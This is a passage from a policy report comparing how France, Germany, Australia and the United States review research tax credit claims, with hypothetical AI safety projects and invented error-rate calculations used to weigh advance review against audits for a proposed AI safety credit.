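2. It files at least six months before the deadline for its first tax credit return on that operation. A company whose financial year ends on 31 December must file that return by 15 May, so a request about research in 2027 would be due by 15 November 2027.
3. The ministry's regional office chooses a scientist from public research to read the file. If the request is complex or comes from a very large company, the regional office can pass it to the ministry's national research directorate.
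4. If something is missing, the office asks for it. The three months then start again when Matrix supplies it.
5. The office approves the project, approves it with conditions, or refuses it with reasons.

The research ministry's (MESR's) template, *Modèle de demande de rescrit « Crédit Impôt Recherche »*, is short but covers the right things. It allows one page to identify the obstacle and review existing knowledge, one page to explain the scientific approach and up to six pages for results obtained or expected. The company also lists the researchers, their qualifications and hours, and the other costs. It can attach documents, so Matrix could include a research plan and early tests of its deception detector. The company also explains how the project relates to its commercial strategy, which would be useful for a safety credit.

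Official sources differ on when to apply. MESR's *Guide du crédit d'impôt recherche* (2025), the ministry's handbook for claimants, gives only the six-month rule, and the template has space for results the company already has and costs it has already incurred. But impots.gouv.fr's *Le rescrit crédit d'impôt recherche*, the tax authority's fact sheet, says that the request must come before the research starts. It adds that silence does not count as approval if the company has already begun spending. Matrix would be safest applying before it starts the research.

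A company that gets a refusal has two months to ask for a second examination, which should take another three months. A panel considers the request, and the company can speak to the panel if it asked to in its request. A new expert reviews the original file, so Matrix would have to make a fresh request if it had new test results.

This is a stronger right than the British and Canadian schemes offer, since neither allows an appeal against a refusal. Having two experts read the same file can also show how consistent the judgments are, but France does not appear to publish how often the second expert disagrees with the first.

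### What the ruling protects

A rescrit covers one company and the operation it described. If Matrix does the work as described, the tax authority cannot later refuse the credit because an auditor judges the science differently. It can still check whether Matrix spent the €4 million and whether the spending falls into categories the law allows. Another laboratory with a nearly identical project would need its own ruling.

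The guide does not give rulings a fixed expiry date. A ruling can cover every year of a multi-year project, but it stops protecting the company once the work no longer matches the description. It also does not protect a company that left out important facts. If Matrix had described Project A only as a deception detector while already planning to use it to speed up training, the tax authority could argue that the description was incomplete.

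Since October 2016, companies have been able to ask for a "rolling" rescrit when a multi-year project changes. The company attaches the original ruling, explains the changes and files at least six months before the tax credit return is due. The tax authority again has three months to answer. This would suit AI research, because a team might change its methods several times in two years and could ask about the changes without justifying the whole project again.

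However, only companies that obtained their first ruling through the tax authority can use this procedure. A company that went directly to the ministry would presumably have to submit a new request. If Matrix took the direct route for Project C, the automated red-teaming system, it would have scientific judges from the start but would find it harder to keep the ruling up to date as it moved from building the system to running it routinely.

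Very small companies can also ask the tax authority to approve a minimum amount of spending. The turnover limit is €450,000 for most service businesses and €1.5 million for companies that mainly sell goods. A small AI safety start-up could settle both the scientific question and part of the accounting in one request, though it would have to renew the spending approval every year.

### The scientific experts

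The ministry's research directorate (DGRI) recruits, trains and pays the experts. Most are current or former researchers at universities, hospitals and public research bodies, including Inria, the national computer science institute. Corbière (2024), in *Recherche et enseignement supérieur*, a parliamentary report on the research budget, counted more than 900 of them. DGRI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), its annual report, gives 700. The pool may have shrunk, or the directorate may have counted differently.

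These experts do much less tax work than Canada's research and technology advisors. The directorate reports 1,000 rescrits and 450 audits for 2025, or about two per expert, as well as 3,000 accreditations, many of them for organisations that do research for others. An expert who spends most of the year in a laboratory should know the recent literature better than a full-time official, which would help in judging whether Project B's training method was new. But somebody who reads two files a year gets little practice applying the legal test, which is probably why the ministry provides training.

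Tax secrecy rules apply to the experts as well as the officials, and an expert who leaks a company's information can face criminal penalties. The company must not contact the expert directly. Experts also promise that they have no position in a private company, or paid work advising others on the credit, that creates a conflict of interest with their audit work for the ministry.

That promise, as the guide describes it, covers jobs and consulting but does not mention research grants, joint laboratories or former students who now work for the claimant. In AI, these ties could matter more than a formal job. The ministry told Corbière that it had difficulty finding experts who knew the subject well enough and were sufficiently distant from the company. It also had trouble keeping enough experts for highly technical subjects. Both problems would probably be worse in AI safety, where so many specialists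 work for AI companies.

### A weaker role in audits

The same experts can review a project after the company claims the credit. The tax authority generally has until the end of the third year after the claim to open an audit, and it can ask the ministry whether the work was research. The ministry can also start its own review of a claim, but officials told Corbière that in practice it waits for a request.

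The company has 30 days to send its evidence and can ask for 30 more. The technical documents should be in French, with English accepted only as an exception, which would be inconvenient for an AI laboratory that keeps its records in English. The ministry can ask for further information twice and may invite the company to a meeting. It then sends its opinion to the company and the tax authority.

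In an audit, the ministry's opinion is only advice, which the tax authority can ignore or never request. The ministry estimated that 80% to 90% of audits of the credit took place without its opinion. Requests for the ministry's help fell from 750 in 2017 to about 400 in 2023, partly because the tax authority asked less often and partly because the files had become larger and took more of the experts' time.

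The tax authority can reject work on scientific grounds without asking a scientist at the ministry. The ministry was involved in only 114 (18%) of the 632 on-site audits that led to a correction of the credit in 2023. Many of the others may have concerned accounting errors that needed no scientific advice, but the published figures do not separate these from corrections made on scientific grounds.

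This makes a rescrit more valuable. Before claiming, Matrix can insist that a ministry scientist judge Project A, and a favourable answer will bind the tax authority. If it waits for an audit, it may never get a scientist's opinion, and even a favourable one might not help. According to the guide, reports from a company's own experts do not bind the tax authority either.

Since 2016, companies in a dispute over a full audit of their accounts have been able to ask for an advisory committee. A senior administrative judge chairs it, alongside a tax official and an official from the research or innovation ministry. The committee can add an expert who has not worked on the case. Its advice is not binding either, but the tax authority usually follows it. The committee does not handle disputes over refund requests.

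### What the figures show

The 1,000 rescrits that the directorate reports may include rulings for young innovative companies, whose separate tax scheme also needs the ministry's opinion. About 16,000 companies receive the research part of the credit, so at most about 6% of them could have obtained a ruling on it in a year. The French total is still far higher than the 80 or so applications a year for Britain's older assurance service.

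France does not appear to publish the share of research ruling requests it approves, how long those rulings take, or how many companies get approval because nobody answered. The best available figures cover rulings on all taxes. The tax authority issued about 22,770 rulings in 2024, took 74 days on average and answered 78% within three months, according to its presentation *La relation de confiance* (DGFiP, 2025). The average for small and medium-sized companies was 52 days.

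Corbière found that the tax authority's computer system records audits that change a company's research credit but not those that leave it unchanged, so nobody can calculate how often auditors find a problem. The system also does not show whether a correction removed all of the credit or only part of it.

| Year | Audits that changed the credit | Total corrected | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
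| 2017 | 951 | €219 million | €230,284 |
| 2020 | 858 | €146 million | €170,163 |
| 2022 | 1,157 | €221 million | €191,011 |
| 2023 | 1,068 | €214 million | €200,375 |

The 2023 total equals less than 3% of the credit companies earned that year, but it is not an estimate of the share of claims that were wrong, because France does not audit the credit at random. It chooses companies that look suspicious, increasingly with the help of data mining. The total also includes corrections to claims from earlier years. Britain's losses also looked small until HMRC began random checks.

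Large companies face much closer attention. On average, about 122 of the nearly 500 large companies that use the credit have it corrected each year, which Corbière puts at 26%. The rate is 6.3% for small and medium-sized companies and the next size up. If Matrix faced the average risk for a large company, it would have roughly a one in four chance of a correction in any year, though not necessarily because of Project A. On-site audits that change the credit take around nine months.

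Corbière criticizes the credit and wants to reduce its cost, but the missing data would be a problem for its defenders too. Other complaints concern the experts, who have no legal duty to debate their findings with the company during an audit, although the ministry often arranges a meeting before it rejects spending. The Court of Auditors, France's public spending watchdog, had earlier recommended that the ministry widen its pool of experts, fund this expansion and give companies a better chance to respond. In *Question écrite n° 37454*, Le Ray asked the finance minister what the government intended to do about these recommendations.

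### Testing the silence rule

The silence rule puts the burden of delays on the government. Without it, an overworked office could leave Matrix waiting until Project A was finished. Britain's pilot and Canada's pre-claim process both have target times, but companies get no remedy if officials miss them. In France, Matrix could plan around an answer, or the lack of one, three months after submitting a complete file.

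The rule also means that requests are approved when the office has a backlog. Suppose an office receives 300 requests in the autumn and has enough experts to review 240 of them in time. The other 60 are approved without a review. If a careful expert would have refused 40% of those, the office has approved 24 projects that do not qualify. With €1.2 million at stake on each, the wrongful payments come to €28.8 million. The other 36 companies receive the approvals they deserved on time.

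The filing rules make such a backlog more likely. Every company whose accounting year is the calendar year has the same 15 November deadline, so requests are likely to arrive together, and all the answers are due by mid-February. An AI safety credit could produce a sharper peak if a few large developers submitted dozens of projects at once.

Officials also cannot easily clear the backlog by refusing everything, because both older editions of the tax bulletin treat a refusal without adequate reasons as an approval once the three months are up. This is a sensible protection against form letters, but it makes a proper refusal more work than an approval. An expert who is short of time therefore has a reason to approve a borderline project or not respond at all.

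Officials can still gain time by finding the file incomplete and asking for another document, because the three months start again when the company sends it. If they asked after 11 weeks, Matrix could wait almost six months, plus the time it needed to reply. The rule therefore protects companies less than it seems to, especially in a new field where an expert can nearly always think of another experiment to ask about.

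The figures for all taxes suggest that late answers are common enough to matter. If research rulings were as slow as the rest, about 220 of the 1,000 would take more than three months. Some of those would still be within the limit because the three-month period had restarted, and others might have come too late to qualify for silent approval. The number of silent approvals could therefore be close to zero or well over 100, and the government should publish it.

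A silent approval does not protect a dishonest company, because the tax authority can still show that the work did not match the description. The authority can also still check the costs. The risk is that an honest request will receive silent approval for work that does not qualify, such as a routine training method that the company has described accurately. Companies would want rulings on exactly these borderline claims.

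For an AI safety credit, silence would count as approval of a project as safety work as well as research. Matrix could then tell customers that the government had certified Project B as safety research when no official had read the file. A legislature could keep most of the benefit of silent approval at less risk if silence protected the company from penalties and interest, but not from having to repay the credit. It could also limit silent approval to small projects, or to one year, so that an official would eventually have to review any large project.

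### Germany and Australia: compulsory agency involvement

Under Germany's Research Allowance Act, in force since 2020, a company needs a certificate from a special certification office before the tax office can grant it the allowance. The company can apply for the certificate before, during or after the work. HMRC's 2025 consultation document nevertheless lists Germany as a country without pre-approval, a description the statute does not support. HMRC may have counted only rulings by a tax authority, or only those that companies must obtain before they start.

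The research ministry gave certification to a group of organisations that already managed public research grants. Reviewers check whether a project is new, involves real uncertainty and follows a plan. The tax office must accept their decision on whether the work is research, but it checks wages and other costs itself. An AI safety credit would need a similar division of labour. Because every claimant must go through certification, scientists review all claimants' projects, not just those of cautious companies.

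The sums are smaller than in France. Since 2026, the allowance has covered up to €12 million of eligible costs a year, normally at 25%, so a large company can receive about €3 million. Matrix would reach that limit with three projects the size of Project A. The cap limits the cost of any single mistake, but an allowance this small would do little to change a large AI developer's plans.

Australia also requires companies to go through an agency, but most get no decision on whether their work is eligible. A company must register its research activities with the government's industry agency every year, within ten months of the end of its financial year, and then claim the tax benefit from the Australian Taxation Office. Registration does not mean that the agency agrees the work is eligible. The agency can examine the work later, and its findings on eligibility bind the tax office.

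A company that wants certainty can ask for an advance finding, which can cover the current year and the next two. A finding on Project A would give Matrix a scientific decision that lasts about as long as a Canadian approval. Without one, Matrix would have a registration number but would be about as uncertain as an American company waiting for an audit. A government would still learn from yearly registrations which projects companies were calling safety research before it had to decide which to examine.

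A safety credit that copied Australia's definition of core research could stop paying for a precaution once the law required it. Australian law separates core research, meaning experiments whose outcome nobody could know in advance, from activities that support it. Work done to comply with statutory requirements or standards cannot be core research. If a government required developers to red-team their models before release, Project C's release tests could not be core research, and Matrix could claim for them only as support for a separate experiment.

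## Approval by an American technical agency: Section 48C and its relatives

Eligible projects have to compete for tax credits under Section 48C of the US tax code, whereas any project that passes the eligibility test can earn tax relief in the British, Canadian, French, German and Australian schemes. Congress fixes the total amount of credit, and the Department of Energy ranks the applicants. The IRS then works down the ranking, giving each successful project a share of the credit, called an allocation, until none is left.

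Section 48C is a tax credit of up to 30% of the cost of equipping a factory to make clean energy products such as solar panels or to process critical materials, or of cutting an existing factory's greenhouse gas emissions. Research facilities do not qualify, according to the IRS's *Common Themes and Issues Seen in Concept Papers Submitted in § 48C(e)*, although a factory that also does some research may. The scheme is therefore good evidence of how a technical agency and a tax authority can share a decision, but it doesn't show much about how well an agency would judge an interpretability tool. Two American tax credits for drug development come closer to funding research.

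Congress created the Section 48C credit in 2009 with $2.3 billion. In 2022 it added $10 billion and reserved at least $4 billion of that for "energy communities", which are areas where a coal mine or coal-fired power plant had closed and the areas next to them.

### From concept paper to credit

The IRS's *Initial Guidance Establishing Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit Allocation Program* (2023) and the IRS's *Guidance Regarding the 2024 Allocation Round of Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit* (2024) set out the procedure for the 2022 money:

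1. The company sends in a concept paper describing the project.
2. The Department of Energy replies with a letter that encourages or discourages a full application. The letter is not binding, so a discouraged company can still apply.
3. The company submits a full application.
4. The department checks that the project is eligible, scores it, and sends the IRS a recommendation and a ranking. The IRS cannot consider a project that the department has not recommended.
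5. The IRS awards credits in order of rank and sends every applicant an allocation letter or a denial letter.
6. Within two years, a winner must show that it has the permits to start building and has kept the promises in its application. The IRS then sends a certification letter.
7. Within two more years, the company must put the factory into service and notify the department. It can then claim the credit on its tax return. A company that misses either deadline loses its allocation.

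Reviewers make the technical judgment when they score the applications. The certification letter comes later and mainly confirms permits and commitments, so it is not the kind of technical certificate Matrix would want for Project A, its interpretability tool.

In the 2024 round, concept papers were due on 21 June and full applications on 18 October. The IRS announced the awards on 10 January 2025, nearly seven months after the first deadline. A full application included up to 30 pages about the project, up to five more about workers and the local community, and a detailed data sheet. The IRS had estimated that the paperwork would take applicants an average of about 110 hours.

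An AI safety credit could easily copy the concept paper. Matrix could describe Project A briefly and find out whether a full application was worth the effort. But there is no public evidence of how well the letters predict the final result. When asked roughly what share of discouraged companies in the 2023 round went on to apply or win, the department said it could not provide this information (Department of Energy's *Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit (§48C) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024)).

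### How reviewers score the projects

Reviewers score each application on four criteria. The details below are for factories that make clean energy products.

| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| Commercial viability | Schedule, permits, funding, management, expected profit, and price compared with similar products |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Emissions the product will help avoid, and emissions from the factory and its suppliers |
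| US supply chains and manufacturing | Whether the project fills a gap in supply, and whether it needs the credit |
| Workforce and community | Number and quality of jobs, agreements with unions and local groups, and local pollution |

The Department of Energy recruits reviewers from inside and outside the federal government. According to its *Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit (48C)*, four senior specialists read each application, one for each of the four criteria. Senior generalists score all four, and early-career reviewers analyse particular points for the others. The specialists and generalists then meet to discuss and combine their scores. Cortes and Lawrence recommended that NeurIPS use similar separate scoring.

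This kind of review is fairly cheap. If one generalist and one early-career reviewer join the four specialists, the six spend about 35 to 49 hours on an application before the meeting. Their fees total $7,300 to $8,700, including $500 each for training and paperwork. That is less than 1% of the $1 million credit Matrix hopes to receive for Project A. However, the specialists earn only about $130 an hour for reading applications, which might not attract many AI safety researchers.

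### When policy changes the ranking

The department does not have to follow the technical scores. It can also consider "program policy factors", which concern the winners as a group. The four factors in 2009 were a spread of locations, a spread of technologies, a mix of project sizes, and regional economic development. By 2024 there were 14, including local public support and benefits to disadvantaged communities.

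These factors can outweigh large differences in technical merit. TIGTA's *Assessment of the Internal Revenue Service's Interpretation of Section 1302* (2013), by the Treasury inspector general who audits the IRS, gives approximate scores for 15 projects in one technology group from the 2009 round. The department recommended a project that scored about 400 and passed over one that scored about 875.

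A congressional subcommittee had asked for the audit because the 2009 law did not mention the policy factors. The IRS and the department had read the law as listing factors they must consider but allowing them to add others. TIGTA found that the awards complied with the tax code, and it made no recommendations.

But TIGTA could not work out which projects would have won on technical merit alone, because the department did not supply the exact scores. During the audit, officials said that they could not find the data and that the people who had compiled it had left. After seeing the draft report, they said they had withheld the data because it would be too confusing.

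The 400-point project may still have been a reasonable choice, since Congress had designed the credit partly to create jobs. The missing scores are harder to defend, because without them the losing company could not tell whether it had lost on technical merit or geography, and auditors could not check whether officials had applied the factors fairly.

### Applications, awards and refusals

Companies have asked for far more credit than was available in both rounds since 2022.

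| | 2009 round | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits sought in concept papers | No such stage | Nearly $42 billion | About $40 billion |
| Full applications | 594 | About 250 | About 350 |
| Credits sought in full applications | No figure found | $13.5 billion | More than $16 billion |
| Projects awarded credits | 183 | Over 100 | Over 140 |
| Credits awarded | $2.3 billion | About $4 billion | About $6 billion |

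The Department of Energy's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces $4 Billion in Tax Credits* (2024) gives the 2023 application figures. For 2024, ESG News' *U.S. Treasury Announces $6 Billion in Tax Credits* gives the number of full applications, and Certrec, a company that sells services to the energy industry, gives the amount requested in them.

The concept papers removed much of the excess demand. According to the IRS, companies submitted more than 800 in 2024, and the government encouraged over 450 projects to submit full applications. Those projects sought $22.5 billion in total. About 40% of full applications succeeded in each of the last two rounds. The success rate in 2009 was 31%, but the department judged that 418 of the 594 projects qualified, so more than half of the rejected projects were eligible.

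A refusal under a scheme like Section 48C therefore means something different from a refusal in France or Canada. Project A could satisfy every reviewer and still receive nothing because other projects scored higher, whereas a rejection by a French expert means that one scientist did not consider it research.

Refused companies have little recourse. When one asked how to appeal, the department pointed only to its debriefing, a conversation about an application's strengths and weaknesses. A company must request a debriefing within 30 business days of the denial letter, and companies that applied despite a letter discouraging them are not eligible. After the 2023 round, applicants who had received written feedback could book a 15-minute video call. Debriefings are meant only to help with future applications, so they were of little use to companies that lost in the final round.

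It is less clear whether a court could overturn a refusal. American law generally allows lawsuits over arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but a court might hesitate to reorder a ranking that mixes technical scores with policy goals. Even if a company won, the government might already have awarded all the available credits to others.

### What an allocation protects

An allocation caps the credit a company can claim, but it does not establish that the project is eligible. The IRS can still examine the tax return, consult the department where appropriate, and decide that the project never qualified. A company with an allocation therefore has less protection than a French company with a rescrit, despite a much longer review.

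A company must report any significant change to its plans, which means any change that a reasonable person would think might have affected the ranking or the award. Moving the factory to a different census tract always counts as a significant change. If the IRS learns of a significant change after making the award, the allocation is void.

This rule would be very hard on AI research. Suppose Matrix won an allocation for Project A and changed its method for detecting deception six months later. In France or Canada, an official would ask whether the new work was still research and still matched the approved description. Under a ranking, the official would also have to decide whether the revised project would still have beaten its competitors. Researchers could therefore lose the credit by following their results instead of sticking to a failing plan.

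The deadlines would also need to change, because a good research project may fail and, unlike a factory, leave nothing to put into service. A safety credit could instead require a report on the results, good or bad.

Tax confidentiality covers the information companies submit. To keep trade secrets out of responses to public records requests, companies also have to mark each confidential passage. The government must publish the names of winners and the amounts of their credits, but only after certification, which can take two years or more. Until then, the law forbids officials to identify a winner without its consent. A week after the last awards, the Department of Energy (2025) published details that the owners of 22 projects had volunteered. Those projects had been allocated nearly $1 billion in total. A similar delay for an AI safety credit would prevent outside researchers from questioning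 a doubtful award until much of the work was over.

### What auditors found afterwards

TIGTA's *Processes for Ensuring Compliance With Qualifying Advanced Energy Project Credit Requirements* (2014) followed the 183 winners of the 2009 round. Thirty-two of them had forfeited $150 million in credits by March 2013 because they had dropped their plans, missed a deadline for submitting documents or moved the project abroad. The IRS had handled these forfeitures properly and offered the credits to other companies.

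The Section 48C program was worse at checking whether winners had built what they proposed. Eight projects had moved, and the IRS had assessed the moves inconsistently. It also had no process for verifying that companies reported significant changes. Of 96 projects that were in service or had already produced a credit claim, neither TIGTA nor the IRS could confirm the location of nine. Noticing that engineers had started using a deception detector to speed up ordinary training would be much harder than locating a factory.

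Seven companies had also claimed $34.5 million in credits for projects that were only partly in service. The original guidance had not fully explained what would happen to those credits if the companies never finished the projects.

The list of winners made it easy to catch false claims by businesses that had not won an allocation. TIGTA found 99 such businesses, which had claimed a total of $30.7 million in credits, and the IRS had already identified all of them by comparing claims with the list. The IRS had not made this comparison for individual taxpayers, and TIGTA found 1,149 who had claimed a total of more than $3 million for 2011 and had no apparent connection to a winner.

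Any scheme that issues certificates could use this check, whether or not it ranked projects. If a technical agency gave the tax authority a list of certified safety projects, with dates and the maximum each company could claim, a computer could reject every claim for a project not on the list. HMRC has no such list for most British claims.

### Unused credits since 2025

The IRS had awarded all $10 billion of the 2022 money by January 2025. The 2022 law allowed it to give revoked credits to other projects, but Congress ended this in July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Existing winners can still earn their credits. If companies forfeit the same share by value as in the 2009 round, about 6.5%, roughly $650 million will go unused.

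As of November 2026, the department was still running the website where winners file their evidence but was not advertising a new round. The two-year deadline for the 2023 winners passed in the spring of 2026, and the deadline for the 2024 winners falls in January 2027. The government does not appear to have published how many projects it has certified or how many have forfeited their credits.

Companies could apply for the credit in only a few short periods over 15 years. That may be tolerable for a company building a factory that takes years to plan. A safety team that had a promising idea just after a deadline would probably start without the credit or work on something else.

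### Orphan drugs: designation without a cap

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs count as treatments for rare diseases. This decision, called orphan designation, gives access to a tax credit with no overall limit. Arbel names this credit as the model for AI safety.

A developer normally has to show that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States and that there is a scientific reason to expect the drug to help. The FDA aims to answer within 90 days. The developer can then claim 25% of what it spends testing the drug in people with that disease between designation and FDA approval. The rate was 50% before 2018, when a cut by Congress took effect. The IRS can check the spending, but it does not have to decide whether the disease is rare.

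Each designation covers one drug for one disease. A drug that sells well for common conditions can therefore still qualify for a rare one, as Humira, a best-selling arthritis drug, has done several times. The company can claim only for trials in the rare disease. Similarly, a certificate for Project B, Matrix's training method for reducing harmful answers, could cover the experiments that tested whether the method reduced harm and leave out the work on user ratings, even though both improved the same product.

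The FDA also lets companies rely on the facts as they stood when they applied. It can revoke a designation if the request contained false information or left out something important, but not merely because the disease later became more common. A safety certificate could similarly protect Matrix, perhaps for a limited period, if another laboratory solved the same problem after Project A had begun. Such protection would suit AI research much better than the Section 48C rule on significant changes.

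Safety, however, has no equivalent of the 200,000-patient limit. An FDA reviewer can check a company's patient estimate against medical records and published studies, while a reviewer of Project B has to decide whether its safety benefit is large enough to count. Even with a numerical limit, a company may try to make a common disease look rare by counting only some of its patients, so the FDA requires a medical reason why the drug would suit only that group. Matrix could similarly describe an ordinary product improvement as protection against a very specific risk.

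### The therapeutic discovery credit of 2010

The health care law of 2010 included $1 billion for small companies developing new treatments and diagnostic tests. Companies with up to 250 employees could recover half of what they spent on a qualifying project in 2009 and 2010, as a tax credit or a cash grant.

Scientists at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, judged whether each project had a reasonable potential to produce a new therapy, reduce long-term health costs or help to cure cancer. Companies had to apply by 21 July 2010, and the IRS had to decide by 29 October, 100 days later. The IRS received about 5,600 applications and approved about 4,600, or roughly 82%, from nearly 3,000 companies.

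The approved projects qualified for far more than $1 billion in total. The government divided the money among them, up to about $244,000 per project, rather than ranking them and paying the best in full. A company that had spent $4 million on a project would have received about 6% of its costs instead of 50%.

The credit is a useful precedent because government scientists judged thousands of research projects in a little over three months. But "reasonable potential" was a low bar, and the scientists would have struggled to study so many files closely in that time. We cannot tell from the approval rate whether the reviewers were right, and the government does not appear to have tested whether two reviewers would have agreed.

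The credit also did little to encourage new research in its first year. Congress passed the law in March 2010 and let companies recover some of what they had already spent in 2009. Those payments may have kept struggling companies in business, but they could not have influenced the decision to start the work.

### Ranking AI safety projects

A fixed pot would limit the cost of an AI safety credit if reviewers were too generous. Ranking could also direct the money towards projects that companies would not otherwise do. In Section 48C, reviewers consider how much a project needs the credit. The policy factors favour projects that are nearly cost-effective but need support to become so, and technical advances that industry is unlikely to pursue alone because of financial uncertainty. Reviewers of an AI safety credit could not reliably tell what Matrix would have done without the money, but they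 might reasonably conclude that Project A needed it more than Project B.

The commercial viability criterion works against this. It rewards secure funding, likely customers and expected profit, which help predict whether somebody will finish a factory. Project B would score well because users prefer the resulting model, but for the same reason Matrix might well develop the method without a credit. A deception detector with no customers would score badly. A safety credit should replace this criterion with a narrower test of whether the team has the people, computing power and model access to finish the research.

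The emissions criterion would also be hard to adapt. Applicants can estimate the tonnes of greenhouse gas a project would avoid and the cost per tonne, which gives reviewers some basis for comparing a battery plant with a cement works. Reviewers would have no common unit for comparing a deception detector with a red-teaming system, so their ranking would depend heavily on which risks they considered most serious.

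Rankings of research are also unreliable near the cut-off, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. An agency that could fund only 40% of applications would face much the same task, and many companies would win or lose by chance. It could rely less on imprecise scores by funding the clear winners and drawing lots among projects that scored similarly.

Political priorities would probably matter even more for AI safety research than they do for factories. Americans for Responsible Innovation's eight fields include both AI security and fairness, and a new administration could move money from one to the other by adding a policy factor, without a change in the law. Congress could prevent this by listing the permitted factors and fixing each field's share of the money. It could also require the agency to keep every score and record its reasons whenever it departs from the technical ranking.

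If the main worry is cost, the legislature could let every certified project qualify and cap the amount each company can claim, as Germany does, instead of ranking projects. Matrix would then know the value of its credit before starting Project A, and reviewers would not have to decide whether Project A was better than another laboratory's work. The total cost would still depend on how many companies applied, but the largest developers could not take most of the money.

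## The same projects under each system: errors, delays and costs

The table compares five ways of handling a borderline claim. The French column describes the direct route to the scientists.

| | Audit after the claim (Britain, US) | HMRC's targeted pilot | Canada's pre-claim approval | French rescrit | Section 48C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Tax authority | Tax authority | Scientists inside the tax authority | Research ministry or National Research Agency | Department of Energy ranks, IRS awards |
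| When | After the claim | Before the claim | Before the work | At least six months before the claim is due | In occasional rounds, before the factory opens |
| Who may apply | Nobody applies; officials choose whom to check | Small and medium-sized companies | Companies with income below C$25 million | Companies of any size | Companies of any size with an eligible factory project |
| Time limit | Usually 12 months to open a check (Britain); three years to assess more tax (US) | 40 days (a target) | Eight weeks (a target) | Three months, after which silence means approval | None; the 2024 round took nearly seven months |
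| What a favourable decision settles | The whole claim, once the time limits pass | One issue on one project | Whether the planned work is research | Whether the work is research | The most the company can claim, but not its eligibility |
| Appeal against refusal | Tribunal or court | None, but the company can still claim | None, but the company can still claim | Second examination by a new expert | None |
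| Cap on total credits | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Large AI developers would probably make the largest safety claims, but neither the new British service nor the new Canadian one would accept them. The Canadian service also excludes projects that involve issues in litigation, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *How to apply for pre-claim approval* (2026).

### One hundred invented projects

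Suppose companies want a $1 million safety credit for each of 100 borderline projects. Half the projects are eligible, meaning a large expert panel with all the evidence would approve them. All the figures in this example are invented except the share of claims audited, 17%, which is HMRC's.

Under the first system, the tax authority audits 17 of the 100 claims and pays the rest. Its auditors correctly judge 70% of the projects they examine, whether the projects are eligible or not.

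Wrongful payments = ineligible projects × (1 − share audited × accuracy) = 50 × (1 − 0.17 × 0.70) = 44.05

Wrongful refusals = eligible projects × share audited × (1 − accuracy) = 50 × 0.17 × 0.30 = 2.55

An ineligible claim has an 88.1% chance of being paid, and an eligible one has a 5.1% chance of being refused. At $1 million a project, the government wrongly pays about $44.1 million and wrongly refuses about $2.6 million.

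Now suppose companies can ask scientists for a ruling first, and the scientists are right 85% of the time. Companies with honest doubts are more likely to ask, so the scientists receive 20 eligible projects and only 5 ineligible ones. Approved projects are safe from audit. Refused applicants claim anyway and face the same audit risk as companies that never asked.

Wrongful payments = 45 × 0.881 + 5 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.881) = 44.14

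Wrongful refusals = 30 × 0.051 + 20 × 0.15 × 0.051 = 1.68

If every project has to go through the same scientists, as in Germany, they wrongly approve 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 ineligible projects and wrongly refuse 7.5 eligible ones.

Finally, suppose the legislature caps the total at $25 million. The scientists approve 50 projects (42.5 eligible and 7.5 ineligible), and officials draw 25 of them at random. On average, the winners include 21.25 eligible projects and 3.75 ineligible ones. The other 28.75 eligible projects get no credit, because the scientists refused 7.5 of them and 21.25 lost the draw.

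| System | Total paid | Wrongful payments | Wrongful refusals | Approved eligible projects left unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 17% | $91.5 million | $44.1 million | $2.6 million | None |
| Voluntary review, then audit | $92.5 million | $44.1 million | $1.7 million | None |
| Compulsory review | $50 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | None |
| Compulsory review with a cap | $25 million | $3.75 million | $7.5 million | 21.25 |

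Voluntary review cuts wrongful refusals by about a third, which helps honest companies, but it hardly changes wrongful payments. If refused applicants dropped their claims, wrongful payments would fall to $40.4 million and wrongful refusals would rise to $4.5 million.

The cap halves wrongful payments only because it halves all payments, so 15% of the money goes to ineligible projects with or without it. Section 48C ranks projects instead of drawing lots, which would improve on these figures if the highest-ranked projects were also the most clearly eligible.

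### Changing the assumptions

Compulsory review prevents more wrongful payments mostly because reviewers examine every project. If the tax authority's own auditors checked all 100 claims at 70% accuracy, wrongful payments would fall from $44.1 million to $15 million, although wrongful refusals would rise to $15 million. Raising their accuracy to 85% would halve both figures, and 95% would cut each to $2.5 million. But auditors who never made a mistake and checked only 17 claims would still allow $41.5 million in wrongful payments.

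Scientists with 85% accuracy would make the same number of errors whether they examined every plan beforehand or every claim afterwards.

No tax authority appears to have published its accuracy on borderline projects, but the 85% figure is plausible. Two reviewers who were each right 85% of the time and made their mistakes independently would disagree on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of projects, which is close to the rate at which the NeurIPS committees disagreed. If each were right 70% of the time, they would disagree on 42%.

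The mix of claims matters as well. The table keeps the original audit rate and both accuracy figures.

| Eligible projects out of 100 | Audit: wrongful payments | Audit: wrongful refusals | Compulsory review: wrongful payments | Compulsory review: wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $70.5 million | $1.0 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| 50 | $44.1 million | $2.6 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
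| 80 | $17.6 million | $4.1 million | $3 million | $12 million |
| 90 | $8.8 million | $4.6 million | $1.5 million | $13.5 million |

If both kinds of error count equally, compulsory review results in $15 million of errors regardless of how many of the 100 projects are eligible. Audit results in a smaller total once about 88 are eligible. A government with a clear definition and mostly honest claimants could therefore do more harm than good by reviewing every project.

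A government might also consider a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment, because a refusal can discourage useful research. With half the projects eligible, audit would be the better choice only if a dollar wrongly refused did more than 7.4 times as much harm as a dollar wrongly paid.

That is a high bar, but it might be met. HMRC estimated in 2020 that each pound of relief under its scheme for larger companies led to between £2.40 and £2.70 of extra research. At that rate, the lost research would have to be worth about three times its cost. HMRC puts the return to society from research at two to four times the return to the company. Supporters of an AI safety credit would presumably put safety research near the top of that range or above it.

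### What reviewing and waiting cost

If each review or audit costs $8,000, about what the Department of Energy pays the reviewers of one Section 48C application, the 17 audits cost $136,000. The voluntary system's 25 reviews and about 14 audits cost $312,000, and compulsory review costs $800,000. The 83 extra examinations under compulsory review would have to cost about $380,000 each to outweigh the reduction in errors.

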